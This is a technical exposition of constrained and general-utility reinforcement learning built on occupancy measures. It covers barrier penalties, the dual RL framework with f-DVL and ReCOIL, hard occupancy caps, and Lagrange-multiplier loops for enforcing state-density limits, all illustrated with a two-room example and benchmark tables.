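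The averaged λ satisfies the flow constraints only approximately, so an agent that follows the recovered policy has a slightly different occupancy from the one the algorithm reports. The theorem bounds the sum of the absolute errors in the constraints by (1−γ)ε/(1+cσ), and the proof establishes this bound as an average over the algorithm's random draws. Solving for the true occupancy magnifies the errors by at most 1/(1−γ), so in the example the true share of time in a dangerous region could exceed the reported share by as much as 0.05 on average. That may be tolerable if the cap is 0.3, but with a cap of 0.01 the designer would need a much smaller ε.

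### The surrogate for variance

The saddle-point method needs a convex ρ, which rules out variance. Junyu Zhang and colleagues get around this with two copies of the occupancy measure, d and a second distribution m. They replace the variance with

Σ m(s,a) R(s,a) − 2 ( Σ m(s,a) r(s,a) ) ( Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) ) + ( Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) )²,

which is the average squared distance, under m, between the reward and the mean reward under d. When m = d, this is exactly the variance. A further penalty, (M/2)·‖m − d‖², pulls the two copies together.

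The method alternates between optimizing d with m fixed, a convex problem that the algorithm above solves, and optimizing m with d fixed, which has a closed-form solution. It runs for a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε and returns the result of a randomly chosen round. That result is guaranteed only to be close to a stationary point of the surrogate, where small changes bring no improvement. This guarantee is weak because the true objective can have poor stationary points. In the two-room example with c = 2, never entering L is a local maximum with a value of 0, while always choosing L has a value of 0.72.

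### What the experiments tested

The experiments use a 10×10 grid with four moves, where the agent sometimes moves in a direction it did not choose. In the first experiment, two routes lead to the goal, and one passes close to squares with large negative rewards. The agent trained without the variance penalty took the risky route, while the agent trained with it avoided the bad squares and still reached the goal. Over 100 simulated runs, the two agents had similar average returns, but the penalized agent's return had lower variance. The dangerous squares in this maze had negative rewards, so avoiding variance also meant avoiding danger, unlike in the two rooms.

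The second experiment tests the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy on a grid where one region had a reward of −5 per step. They then set that region's reward to 0, made the agent's moves more reliable and trained again, with the old occupancy measure as the prior. The agent with the KL penalty learned faster than the one without it and, unlike that agent, continued to avoid the region. They compare this to a mouse that refuses food from a feeder that once gave it electric shocks, even after the current is off. Avoiding the region is a handicap if the danger has gone, but it is valuable when the new reward function has left out a danger that is still there.

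Neither experiment includes a safe-set limit, a barrier or a peak risk. The only comparison is with an agent that has no caution, so the results do not show whether caution works better than an ordinary cost budget.

### Does a barrier secure the limit?

The paper says that with a large enough c, the best policy under a barrier will meet all of its job requirements. In the two-room example, the barrier for d(L) ≤ 0.3 gives the problem

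maximise d(L) + c·ln(0.3 − d(L)).

The slope of this objective is 1 − c/(0.3 − d(L)), which is zero at d(L) = 0.3 − c. With c = 0.01 the agent spends 0.29 of its time in L, and with c = 0.1 it spends 0.2. Any positive c keeps the agent within the limit, because the penalty is infinite at the limit. A larger c widens the safety margin but reduces reward, like the margin conservative learning algorithms add to reach zero violation. With m linear limits, the reward is at most m·c below that of the best policy within the limits. This is a standard result from interior-point optimisation, where solvers shrink c towards zero.

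A barrier has an advantage over a fixed penalty, which could not single out 0.3. The fraction c/(0.3 − d(L)) acts as a penalty per unit of time in L, and it rises as the margin shrinks. At the solution it equals 1, the same as the Lagrange multiplier for the cap, but because it changes with d(L), the agent is not indifferent between policies with different occupancies of L.

The results above apply to the exact solution. The convergence theorem does not directly cover barriers, because it assumes that the slope of ρ stays below σ for every λ the search could visit, and a barrier's slope grows without bound near the limit. The search can also visit occupancies beyond the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. In the two-room example it starts at such an occupancy, because equal weight on all four state-action pairs gives d(L) = 0.5, and 0.3 − 0.5 is negative. The paper checks the slope condition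 for peak risk and the KL divergence, but not for barriers.

One repair is to replace the barrier with its tangent line wherever the margin is below some small τ. The product cσ is then c/τ, and the theorem applies. But the penalty at the limit is now finite, so if c is below τ, the best policy is to ignore the limit and always choose L. With τ = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the exact solution is d(L) = 0.28 and the sample bound is 25 times the bound without caution. The error ε must also be small enough that a nearly optimal answer cannot use up the margin of 0.02. For a plain cap, it is simpler to add the linear constraint with its own multiplier. Caution is more useful for goals that no linear constraint can express, such as staying close to a prior.

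### From tables to parameterised policies

The algorithm above stores a number for every state-action pair. In *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020), Junyu Zhang, Koppel and colleagues removed that requirement. Their method maximises any concave function F(λ) over policies with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The Bellman equation does not hold for such objectives, so it improves the policy directly by following the gradient of F with respect to θ.

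By the chain rule, this gradient is the ordinary policy gradient for the reward function z(s,a) = ∂F/∂λ(s,a), evaluated at the current occupancy. Later papers call z a pseudo-reward. With the barrier at 0.3 and c = 0.02, the pseudo-reward for a step in L is 1 − 0.02/(0.3 − d(L)). At d(L) = 0.2 it is 0.8, which encourages the agent to visit L. It falls to zero at d(L) = 0.28, and by d(L) = 0.29 it is −1, which discourages further visits.

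To compute z this way, the learner has to know λ, and estimating a distribution over a large space is slow. The paper avoids this by treating z as another unknown. It uses the conjugate of F, defined as F*(z) = the smallest value of Σ zλ − F(λ) over λ. For a concave F, under mild conditions, F(λ) is in turn the smallest value of Σ zλ − F*(z) over z, and the z that achieves it is the pseudo-reward. The sum Σ zλ is the return V(θ;z) that the policy would earn if z were the reward, which the learner can estimate from sample runs without estimating λ itself. The theorem then gives the gradient as the limit, as δ goes to zero, of the vector x that solves

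maximise over x the minimum over z of V(θ;z) − F*(z) + δ [ ∇V(θ;z)·x − ½‖x‖² ].

When δ is very small, the first two terms fix z at the pseudo-reward. The bracketed expression is then largest when x equals the ordinary policy gradient for that reward. With n sample runs, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Zhang and colleagues show that gradient ascent on the policy does not get stuck at a poor local maximum, even though F(λ) is generally not concave in the policy. They attribute this to what they call hidden convexity. Because F is concave in λ, it rises along the straight line from the current occupancy measure to the best one. In policy space that line becomes a curve, but the first small step along it still increases F, so a policy that no small change can improve must already be optimal. The gap to the best value shrinks as 1/t after t steps, and exponentially fast if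 F is strongly concave. For plain reward, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps, down from 1/ε² in the earlier analysis by Agarwal and colleagues.

The argument requires each occupancy measure to correspond to exactly one setting of the parameters. The paper verifies this for tabular policies when the starting distribution covers every state, but it generally fails for neural networks. The proof of global convergence therefore mostly does not extend beyond the tabular case, although the method does. Barriers are again a problem because the bound on the gradient error assumes that F is defined and smooth everywhere.

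This time the authors tested a barrier, on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes. They added obstacles that incur a cost and tried barrier weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4. The agent without a barrier earned the most reward and hit obstacles most often, and the agent with a weight of 4 had the lowest cost and the lowest reward. The two-room formula predicts this trade-off between margin and reward.

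### Recent work on nonlinear objectives

Estimating λ is still the main obstacle for large problems. The equation for a value function relates each state to the next one, so a learner can improve its estimate from single transitions, but the equation for occupancy involves all the states that could have come before, which makes a similar method hard to design. In *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) fit a probability model, such as a neural network, to the states the agent visits, by maximum likelihood. They compute the pseudo-reward from the fitted model, only at the states and actions that occur in the sample runs, and then take an ordinary policy gradient step. The estimation error grows with the number of parameters in the model rather than the number of states. In tests on learning from demonstrations, including some with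 continuous states, the method scaled better than counting visits.

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* argues that standard deep learning algorithms need little change. Actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value, already make small local updates, and any differentiable objective is approximately linear over a small enough step. It is therefore enough to replace the reward with the pseudo-reward at each update. Q-learning does not carry over directly because it relies on the Bellman equation for optimal values. In a 5×5 grid, the paper's own algorithm looked for two policies that were as different as possible while staying close to a reference policy that avoided certain squares. It came close to the best solution and outperformed an ordinary policy gradient with a multiplier. With neural networks, the paper claims only local optima.

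These methods do not deliberately explore, and the primal-dual algorithm for caution needed a simulator that could start from any state. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) remove both the simulator and the assumption that the data already cover the important states in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They assume that the transition probabilities depend linearly on known features, and they add a bonus to the estimated value of actions whose outcomes are still uncertain. The number of runs grows as 1/ε⁴ if each update uses only fresh runs. Reusing old runs lowers this to 1/ε², up to an error that depends on the class of policies.

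Their conditions are awkward for safety limits. The objective must have a bounded slope that changes smoothly, so a limit can be written as a penalty on violations but not as a log barrier. The objective must also be a sum of separate terms, one for each step of the run, which suits a limit on the risk at step 5 better than a limit on total time. The slope at each state-action pair may depend on only a limited number of pairs, and the smoothness constant in the bound grows with that number. A separate penalty for each pair meets this condition easily, but a penalty on the total time in a large region makes the slope at each pair depend on every pair in the region.

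Other recent work examines cases where the stated objective differs from the one that matters in deployment, such as when the number of runs differs. For strongly convex penalties, Santos and colleagues proved that the expected penalty over K real runs exceeds the penalty on expected occupancy by at least an amount proportional to the variance between runs and inversely proportional to K. With a log barrier, a single run beyond the limit can make the excess infinite.

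The objective may also be wrong. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against the worst objective in a chosen set. They show that constrained reinforcement learning fits this scheme if the set consists of objectives with different Lagrange multipliers, and state that the two problems are equivalent whenever the set contains an optimal multiplier. In the two-room example, the two problems have the same best value but not always the same optimal policies. The optimal multiplier for d(L) ≤ 0.3 is 1. If the set allows multipliers from 0 to 1, the worst-case value is 0.3 for any d(L) between 0.3 and 0.9, so an agent that always chooses L counts as a solution. Allowing multipliers up to 2 leaves only d(L) = 0.3. A designer who caps the multipliers should therefore set the cap well above the largest multiplier that the limit is expected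 to need.

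## What does the dual RL of Sikchi and colleagues do, and where would a safety constraint enter?

The KL penalty of Junyu Zhang and colleagues keeps an agent near a prior that avoided danger. Sikchi and colleagues use a similar penalty because their agent learns offline, from a fixed log of earlier experience, and can only guess the value of actions missing from the log. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value will favour guesses that are too high. Penalizing the agent for straying from the log limits this error.

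Let d_D(s,a) be the share of the log's steps in state s with action a. The problem is

maximise Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) − α·D_f(d‖d_D)
subject to the flow constraints, with no d(s,a) negative.

The number α > 0 sets the weight of the penalty, which is an f-divergence:

D_f(d‖d_D) = Σ d_D(s,a) f( d(s,a)/d_D(s,a) ).

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x ln x gives the KL divergence, (x−1)² gives the χ² divergence, and ½|x−1| gives total variation. The fraction inside f is the density ratio, w(s,a). A ratio of 3 means the pair (s,a) takes up three times as large a share of the learned policy's time as it does of the log.

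Sikchi and colleagues use "dual RL" for any method that solves this problem through its dual. They credit the general framework to Nachum and Dai. They themselves show that many existing algorithms fit it, and they propose two new ones.

### Eliminating the occupancy measure

As in the derivation of the occupancy LP, each flow constraint gets a multiplier V(s). Collecting the terms that contain d(s,a) gives

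(1−γ) Σ μ(s)V(s) + Σ d(s,a) e(s,a) − α Σ d_D(s,a) f(w(s,a)),

where e(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s). This residual is positive exactly when V breaks the value LP's inequality for s and a. Since d = w·d_D, everything after the first term fits under one sum:

Σ d_D(s,a) [ w(s,a) e(s,a) − α f(w(s,a)) ].

Each w(s,a) appears in only one bracket, so we can maximise the brackets one at a time. The largest value of w·e − α f(w) over w ≥ 0 is α f*(e/α), where f* is the convex conjugate: f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0. The occupancy measure has now dropped out, leaving the dual-V problem:

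minimise over V: (1−γ) Σ μ(s)V(s) + α Σ d_D(s,a) f*( e(s,a)/α ).

This problem penalizes positive residuals, which the value LP forbids. As α shrinks, the penalty on any positive residual grows without limit and the problem turns back into the value LP. The best w is the slope of f* at e/α, so the solution V also gives the density ratio at every state and action. For the χ² divergence, w = 1 + e/(2α), or zero if that is negative.

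Suppose the two-room log comes from the trusted policy used earlier, which chooses L with probability 0.1 at every step and spends 0.09 of its time in L. With the χ² divergence and α = 0.1, the solution is V(C) = 0.90 and V(L) = 1.43.

| Choice | Share of log | Residual | Density ratio | New occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C→C | 0.819 | −0.090 | 0.55 | 0.450 |
| C→L | 0.091 | 0.386 | 2.93 | 0.267 |
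| L→C | 0.081 | 0.381 | 2.90 | 0.235 |
| L→L | 0.009 | 0.857 | 5.29 | 0.048 |

The new policy spends 0.283 of its time in L. The ratio is largest for the rarest choice, staying in L, which becomes more than five times as common as in the log but accounts for only about a sixth of the divergence.

### Why logged samples are enough

The dual-V problem contains two averages, one over starting states and one over the log. A program can estimate both by randomly sampling starting states and recorded steps (s, a, r, s′). It needs no formula for d_D or the transition probabilities, and it never has to estimate the value of an action that nobody took. The log must still include every state-action pair the learned policy would use, because multiplying a pair's zero share of the log by any finite ratio still gives zero.

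Random transitions also bias the estimate. The residual averages over next states, but each recorded step supplies only one of them. Because f* is convex, applying it to single samples gives too high a value on average. Suppose f*(y) = max(0, y) and the next state makes the residual +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true residual is 0, so f* should also be 0, but the f* values of the samples average ½. Nachum and Dai note that many papers ignore this bias.

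### The dual-Q problem

Solving the dual-V problem gives values and density ratios, and we then have to extract a policy from them. With a short list of actions, we can divide d(s,a) by d(s) as usual. For a robot with continuous actions, a common method is to train a network to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by its density ratio.

The dual-Q problem instead keeps the policy as an unknown. For a fixed policy π, we can write one flow constraint per state and action:

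d(s,a) = π(a|s) [ (1−γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) ].

These |S||A| equations have only one solution, the occupancy measure of π, so the condition d ≥ 0 becomes redundant. Their multipliers form a function Q(s,a). The same steps as before lead to

maximise over π the minimum over Q of
(1−γ) Σ μ(s)π(a|s)Q(s,a) + α Σ d_D(s,a) f*( e_Q(s,a)/α ),

where e_Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)π(a′|s′)Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), and f* now ranges over negative x as well. A minimisation inside a maximisation is harder to carry out reliably than a single minimisation. In return, the policy comes out directly. Nachum and Dai also show that, once Q is optimal, the gradient with respect to π equals the policy gradient that fresh experience under π would give, for a reward that includes the penalty.

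The equations already determine d, so the reward does not affect it. Nachum and Dai use this to evaluate a fixed policy π. They set the reward to zero, choose f(x) = ½x² and solve for Q. The residual e_Q(s,a) then equals the density ratio of π at every state and action. Averaging a cost over the log, weighted by these ratios, gives the expected cost of π without running the policy. The same ratios can be used for any cost function.

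All of these results follow from the Fenchel–Rockafellar duality theorem. For convex functions f and g and a matrix A, it equates the smallest value of f(x) + g(Ax) with the largest value of −f*(−Aᵀy) − g*(y), under mild conditions. In reinforcement learning, x is the occupancy measure, A encodes the flow constraints, and g is zero where those constraints hold and infinite elsewhere. Any limit on occupancy can be added to the objective in the same way.

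### Which known algorithms are cases of dual RL?

Sikchi and colleagues show that algorithms with quite different motivations solve the dual-V or dual-Q problem for particular choices of f, reward and data.

| Algorithm | Original idea | Form in dual RL |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | Learn deliberately pessimistic values | dual-Q with χ² |
| XQL | Model errors in value estimates with a Gumbel distribution | dual-V with KL |
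| OptiDICE | Estimate density ratios directly | dual-V |
| IQ-Learn | Infer values from an expert's choices | dual-Q with zero reward and only expert data |
| SMODICE | Match an expert's occupancy with the help of other data | dual-V with KL |

CQL (conservative Q-learning) shows how the match works. For the χ² divergence, the conjugate in the dual-Q problem is f*(y) = y + y²/4. Its squared term becomes the usual squared Bellman error. The flow constraints for the logged data cancel most of the linear term, leaving the average Q of the actions that π would choose in the logged states minus the average Q of the recorded actions. Minimising that difference lowers the values of unfamiliar actions and raises those of recorded ones, which is the pessimism CQL was designed to produce.

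The match with CQL, XQL and IQ-Learn requires a semi-gradient, which treats the next state's value as a constant when differentiating the loss. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025, with Sikchi as a co-author) proved in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* that dual-V methods with a semi-gradient learn a ratio of action probabilities, π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), where π_D is the policy that generated the logged data. The original problem uses the ratio of occupancies instead. The unification therefore shows that the algorithms have the same loss functions, but not that they all find the same regularised occupancy measure.

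The framework does not cover Decision Transformer and similar methods, which predict actions by supervised learning and have no term that maximises return. It also does not cover PPO, a common method for online training, because PPO measures divergence from a policy that changes during training, whereas the framework assumes a fixed reference. Researchers are still studying how to choose f. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026) builds f from two separate functions and includes OptiDICE's choice as a special case.

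### f-DVL

XQL's training sometimes diverges, and the dual form explains why. The conjugate of x ln x is e^(y−1), so a residual ten times as large as α produces a loss term of about 8,100. Sikchi and colleagues replace the exponential with low-degree polynomials and call the result f-DVL, for dual-V learning. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) by least squares. This averages over next states and so avoids the single-sample bias.
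2. Fit V by minimising the average over the log of (1−ω)V(s) + ω·g(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The function g(y) is max(0, y) in the total variation version and max(0, y + y²/4) in the χ² version.
3. Train the policy to imitate the log, giving more weight to actions whose Q exceeds V.

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. As it approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best action logged in s, so the method approximates a maximum over actions without evaluating any that were not logged. The main offline experiments used 0.7 or 0.8.

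Neither g is the exact conjugate. For χ², the conjugate levels off at −1 when y is very negative, but f-DVL uses a floor of 0. Sikchi and colleagues say this improved performance, but their comparison on 12 tasks is less clear, with an average score of 71.8 for a floor of 0 and 72.8 for a floor of −1.

Sikchi and colleagues tested f-DVL on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated control tasks with recorded data. D4RL normalises scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets about 100. IQL (implicit Q-learning) is an earlier method that also learns only from recorded actions.

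| Task | XQL | IQL | CQL | f-DVL (χ²) | f-DVL (total variation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 0.0 | 70.0 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 60.2 |
| kitchen-partial | 48.6 | 46.3 | 49.8 | 58.8 | 70.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 95.1 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 90.7 | 98.0 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 52.1 | 68.7 |

On the maze task, where a four-legged robot has to find its way to a goal, f-DVL worked and XQL failed completely, but f-DVL still scored lower than IQL. The XQL scores come from a rerun. The originally published scores were the best average return during training, while Sikchi and colleagues report the return of the last iterate, after a million training steps. The last iterate is the fairer measure of a policy that an operator would deploy.

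These scores date from 2023, and later methods have scored higher. Xu and colleagues reached 86.5 on the same maze task in 2025. They converted action ratios back into occupancy ratios, discarded the recorded steps with a ratio of zero, and trained again on the rest.

### ReCOIL

The second algorithm, ReCOIL, learns by imitation. It is given a few expert demonstrations and a large log of mostly poor behaviour, but no reward. The aim is to make d equal to the expert's occupancy d_E.

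Earlier methods rewrote the KL divergence from the expert using the occupancy d_S of the poorer log:

D(d‖d_E) = D(d‖d_S) − Σ d(s,a) ln( d_E(s,a)/d_S(s,a) ).

The logarithm of d_E/d_S then acts as a reward, so any dual method for offline learning applies. But the lower-quality dataset has to cover everything the expert does, because the logarithm is infinite where d_S is zero. A separate network, the discriminator, must also estimate the ratio, and its errors carry over into the policy.

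ReCOIL instead compares two mixtures, βd + (1−β)d_S and βd_E + (1−β)d_S, with β between 0 and 1. The two are equal only when d = d_E, and the second is positive wherever either dataset has examples. With the χ² divergence, the loss raises Q at the expert's choices, lowers it at the policy's choices in other logged states and keeps the values of successive states consistent. In practice Q could grow without limit, so Sikchi and colleagues keep Q at the expert's choices near a fixed target of 200.

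In one test with halfcheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the training data contained one labelled expert demonstration and about a million random steps, with 30 unlabelled expert runs mixed in. ReCOIL scored 76.9, against 2.3 for SMODICE and 88.8 for the expert. On the walker2d robot with the same kind of data, SMODICE scored higher, at 107.2 to ReCOIL's 83.2. When the log contained human demonstrations, imitating all of it came close to ReCOIL on some tasks, such as a hammering task where it scored 122.6 to ReCOIL's 125.2.

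### Where a safety budget would enter

The paper is about performance and imitation. It sets no safety budget and reports no safety costs. Its appendix warns that demonstrations may contain harmful behaviour, and that high-stakes use without suitable checks could have serious consequences.

A cost budget nevertheless fits the dual-V problem easily. The constraint Σ c(s,a)d(s,a) ≤ (1−γ)b gets a multiplier λ ≥ 0. Its terms join those that already contain d(s,a), so the reward r becomes r − λc and the problem becomes

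minimise over V and λ ≥ 0: (1−γ) Σ μ(s)V(s) + (1−γ)bλ + α Σ d_D(s,a) f*( [e(s,a) − λc(s,a)]/α ).

A cap d(s) ≤ κ(s) on the occupancy of each state works the same way. Each state gets a multiplier σ(s) ≥ 0, which we subtract from the reward for each step there, and the objective gains the term Σ κ(s)σ(s). For a lower bound on occupancy, we add the multiplier to the reward instead.

The objective is jointly convex in V and the constraint multipliers, so in a finite MDP with exact averages a single minimisation finds both. COptiDICE, the constrained version of OptiDICE, uses the budget form. However, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) found in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that semi-gradient methods such as f-DVL cannot estimate the costs this form needs.

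The divergence penalty also removes the indifference that made fixed prices useless in the two-room example. With the log above, the χ² divergence and α = 0.1, a price of λ on each step in L gives

d(L) = 0.09 + 0.193(1−λ).

Each multiplier between 0 and 1 now leads to a single occupancy. For a cap of d(L) ≤ 0.2, a multiplier of about 0.43 makes the agent that maximises the adjusted objective meet the cap exactly. The drawback is that the penalty keeps the agent near the log even where departing from it would be safe. Even without a cap, the penalty reduces d(L) from 0.9 to 0.283.

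### A hard cap as a choice of f

A safety limit can also enter through f itself. The derivation below is this reference's own, not a result from Sikchi and colleagues. For a number C of at least 1, let

f(x) = 0 if 0 ≤ x ≤ C, and infinity otherwise.

This function is convex with f(1) = 0. The divergence D_f(d‖d_D) is zero if every density ratio is at most C, and infinite if any ratio exceeds C. Subtracting it from the reward therefore imposes

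d(s,a) ≤ C·d_D(s,a) for every s and a,

which is the earlier cap relative to a trusted policy, and limits even unlisted costs to C times their level in the log.

The conjugate is the largest value of xy for x between 0 and C. If y is positive, the best x is C, and if y is negative, the best x is 0. Hence f*(y) = C·max(0, y). In the dual-V problem α cancels, leaving

minimise over V: (1−γ) Σ μ(s)V(s) + C Σ d_D(s,a) max(0, e(s,a)).

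Violating one of the value LP's inequalities now adds a penalty of C·d_D(s,a) per unit of violation, because d(s,a) is the multiplier for that inequality and the cap limits it to C·d_D(s,a).

With the two-room log and C = 3, the minimum is 0.27, the same value the occupancy LP gave for this cap. It occurs at V(C) = 0 and any V(L) between 0 and 1. The χ² solution in the table above reached nearly the same occupancy of L, 0.283, but its ratio for L→L was 5.29, which would break this cap.

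The hard cap's conjugate has a corner at zero, so a residual of exactly zero leaves the density ratio undetermined. In the example this happens for C→C, where the slope allows any ratio from 0 to 3 and only the flow constraints fix it at 0.56. We can avoid this problem by setting f(x) = (x−1)² between 0 and C, and infinity elsewhere. The ratio is then 1 + e/(2α), cut off at 0 and C. As α shrinks, the solution's reward approaches the best that the hard cap allows.

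A log may also weight steps differently from the occupancy measure. If every run starts in the same state and γ = 0.99, every policy spends at least 1% of its discounted time in that state. Suppose the log weights all steps equally and consists of 1,000-step runs that never return to the starting state. That state then makes up 0.1% of the log, so no policy can meet a cap with C below 10. Weighting step t by γᵗ removes almost all of the mismatch.

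### How close do existing methods come to the hard cap?

The total variation version of f-DVL contains most of this cap already. Its function g(y) = max(0, y) is the hard-cap conjugate for C = 1. Dividing its loss by 1−ω gives

V(s) + C·max(0, Q(s,a) − V(s)), with C = ω/(1−ω).

For each state, the minimum over V is the value of a quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1/C of recorded actions. Sikchi and colleagues' settings of 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to C = 2.33 and C = 4, or the top 43% and 25% of actions. But f-DVL propagates the threshold V(s) rather than the average value of the actions above it. It then trains its policy with unbounded exponential weights, so the final policy is not guaranteed to satisfy any cap.

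Even if it did, the cap would apply to action ratios, which multiply from step to step. In the two-room example, an agent allowed to triple each action's probability can choose L with probability 0.3 at every step. Its occupancy of L is 0.27, the same as under the occupancy cap, but it spends 0.081 of its time on L→L, nine times the log's share.

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a constraint close to the hard cap. It starts from two sets of demonstrations, one safe but possibly slow, and the other effective but possibly unsafe. The agent minimizes its KL divergence from the effective set, but may take only actions that the safe demonstrators would take in the same states. This amounts to capping the agent's occupancy at C·d_S, where d_S is the safe demonstrators' occupancy and C grows without limit, because the cap stays at zero wherever d_S is zero and has no effect elsewhere.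 In the dual, the constraint becomes a bonus λ for each step inside the safe region.

Seo and colleagues choose this form because minimizing a divergence from the safe demonstrations would also reproduce their slowness. They report better results than earlier methods on a safety benchmark and on a real mobile robot, and prove that the ideal solution avoids unsafe regions with high probability. But their formula for the density ratio is an exponential, so with a finite λ some occupancy remains wherever the effective demonstrations go outside the safe region.

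An unlimited C also lets the agent do too much of something that is safe in small amounts. If careful drivers spend 0.1% of their time on the hard shoulder of a motorway, the agent could drive there all day. With C = 10, it could spend at most 1% of its time there.

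## How is an occupancy limit enforced during learning, and why do multiplier methods oscillate?

When the transition probabilities are known, a solver treats an occupancy limit as one more linear constraint. A learner that knows its environment only through experience usually has to find the right Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes time in the limited states, by trial and error. It trains a policy with the current multiplier, measures how much time the policy spends in those states, and adjusts the multiplier. In the two-room example, this search finds the right multiplier, but the policy never settles at the limit.

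### The basic loop

Qin and colleagues use such a loop for limits on the density of every state. Each state has a price σ₊(s) for exceeding its upper limit and a price σ₋(s) for falling short of its lower limit. All prices start at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Replace the reward r(s,a) with r(s,a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s).
2. Train a policy on the new reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
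3. Run the policy and estimate the density ρ(s) of each state.
4. Add α(ρ(s) − ρ_max(s)) to σ₊(s) and α(ρ_min(s) − ρ(s)) to σ₋(s), where α is a step size, and set any negative price to zero.

Each round, the penalty for visiting a state rises if the state's density is over its upper limit and falls if it is under. The loop stops when every density is within its limits and only limits that the policy meets exactly have a positive multiplier.

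In a finite MDP, step 3 only requires counting. For each of N recorded runs, the program adds γʲ/N to a state's total whenever the run visits that state at step j. In a continuous space a run almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so Qin and colleagues spread each visit over nearby states with a kernel K, a bump-shaped function that integrates to 1:

ρ(s) = (1/N) Σ γʲ K(s − sᵢⱼ), summed over runs i and steps j.

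They then update the prices at a sample of states and interpolate between them.

A wide kernel can hide a violation. Suppose a robot in a corridor spends 10% of its time in a dangerous strip 10 cm wide and the rest far away. Its true density in the strip is 1 per metre, but a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 50 cm gives an estimate of 0.08 per metre. The robot could therefore exceed its limit more than tenfold before the multiplier rose. A narrower kernel fixes this but needs more data, especially when the state has many variables. If the designer only wants to limit total time in the strip, the algorithm can count the steps spent there instead of estimating a density.

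Huang and Jiang (2024), in *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient*, estimate how the occupancy changes with the policy's parameters, again without a kernel. For runs of fixed length, let d_h(s) be the probability of being in state s at step h. The gradient ∇ln d_h(s′) is the average of ∇ln π(a|s) + ∇ln d_{h−1}(s) over the states s and actions a that led to s′. Least-squares regression can estimate this average, so a network can learn the gradients one step at a time. Nonlinear objectives also require an estimate of the occupancy itself, which Huang and Jiang obtain by maximum likelihood.

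### How well does the loop work?

Qin and colleagues tested their multiplier updates on a simulated delivery company whose vans must visit every service point at least a set amount on their way to a shipping centre. They compared the updates with a random search that draws many sets of multipliers, keeps those that come closest to meeting the limits, and draws new sets near them. Both methods had 600 seconds to run.

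| Service points | Minimum density | Price updates: time, travel cost | Random search: time, travel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 s, 2.91 | 164 s, 3.85 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 4.0 s, 6.16 | 527 s, 6.00 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.5 s, 10.23 | 162 s, 10.26 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 154 s, 14.06 | no solution |

The multiplier updates solved all nine versions of the task, and the random search solved six. The updates did better because they adjust each limit's multiplier using that limit's violation, while the random search has to sample up to 100 multipliers together.

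In the Manhattan vehicle task, which has 1,024 road junctions and 137 charging stations, the loop kept vehicle densities within the stations' limits. Three methods designed for cost budgets exceeded some of those limits, even though Qin and colleagues had converted the limits into budgets. In a simulated Mars rover task with one dangerous area, the loop and a budget method did about equally well. These results fit the earlier argument that density limits are mainly a computational convenience, useful when there are many limits.

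### Prices for other kinds of limit

De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, extend the idea to limits on action probabilities and on moves between consecutive states or actions. Their method, DualCRL, learns a change to the reward for each constraint and can combine several kinds of constraint. They tested it on two small environments, chosen because they are easy to interpret.

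For limits that are linear in d, the Lagrangian gives the change to the reward directly:

| Requirement | Change to the reward |
|---|---|
| Expected cost within a budget | −λc(s,a) at every step |
| Occupancy of state s at most κ | −σ at every step in s |
| Action a has probability at most p in state s | −(1−p)η for taking a in s, +pη for any other action in s |
| Moves from s to s′ at most a given share of steps | −τ for each such move |

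In the third row, the penalty and the bonus cancel on average when the agent takes the action with probability exactly p. Together they therefore discourage the action without discouraging visits to state s. The penalty without the bonus would also teach the agent to avoid s.

The last row can distinguish the "visitor" from the "settler", which both spend 0.3 of their time in L. The visitor chooses to move from C to L on 23% of discounted steps, while the settler does so on 3%. A 5% cap on such moves therefore permits the settler and excludes the visitor, without needing a flag in the state. Limits on consecutive actions, such as a ban on going from full throttle to full braking, are linear in occupancy only if the state records the previous action.

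De Cooman and Suykens also treat imitation of a teacher policy π_T as a change to the reward, adding the term −α ln(π(a|s)/π_T(a|s)). The designer fixes the weight α, which sets how strongly the agent imitates the teacher, while the method learns the multipliers on the limits.

### The right price does not pick out a safe policy

When we apply the loop to the cap d(L) ≤ 0.3 with α = 0.1, the agent spends 0.9 of its time in L if the multiplier λ is below 1 and none if it is above 1, as with the fixed penalties described earlier. λ rises by 0.06 in each round when the agent spends 0.9 of its time in L and falls by 0.03 in each round when it spends none.

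| Round | Price | d(L) after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| 18 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 21 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

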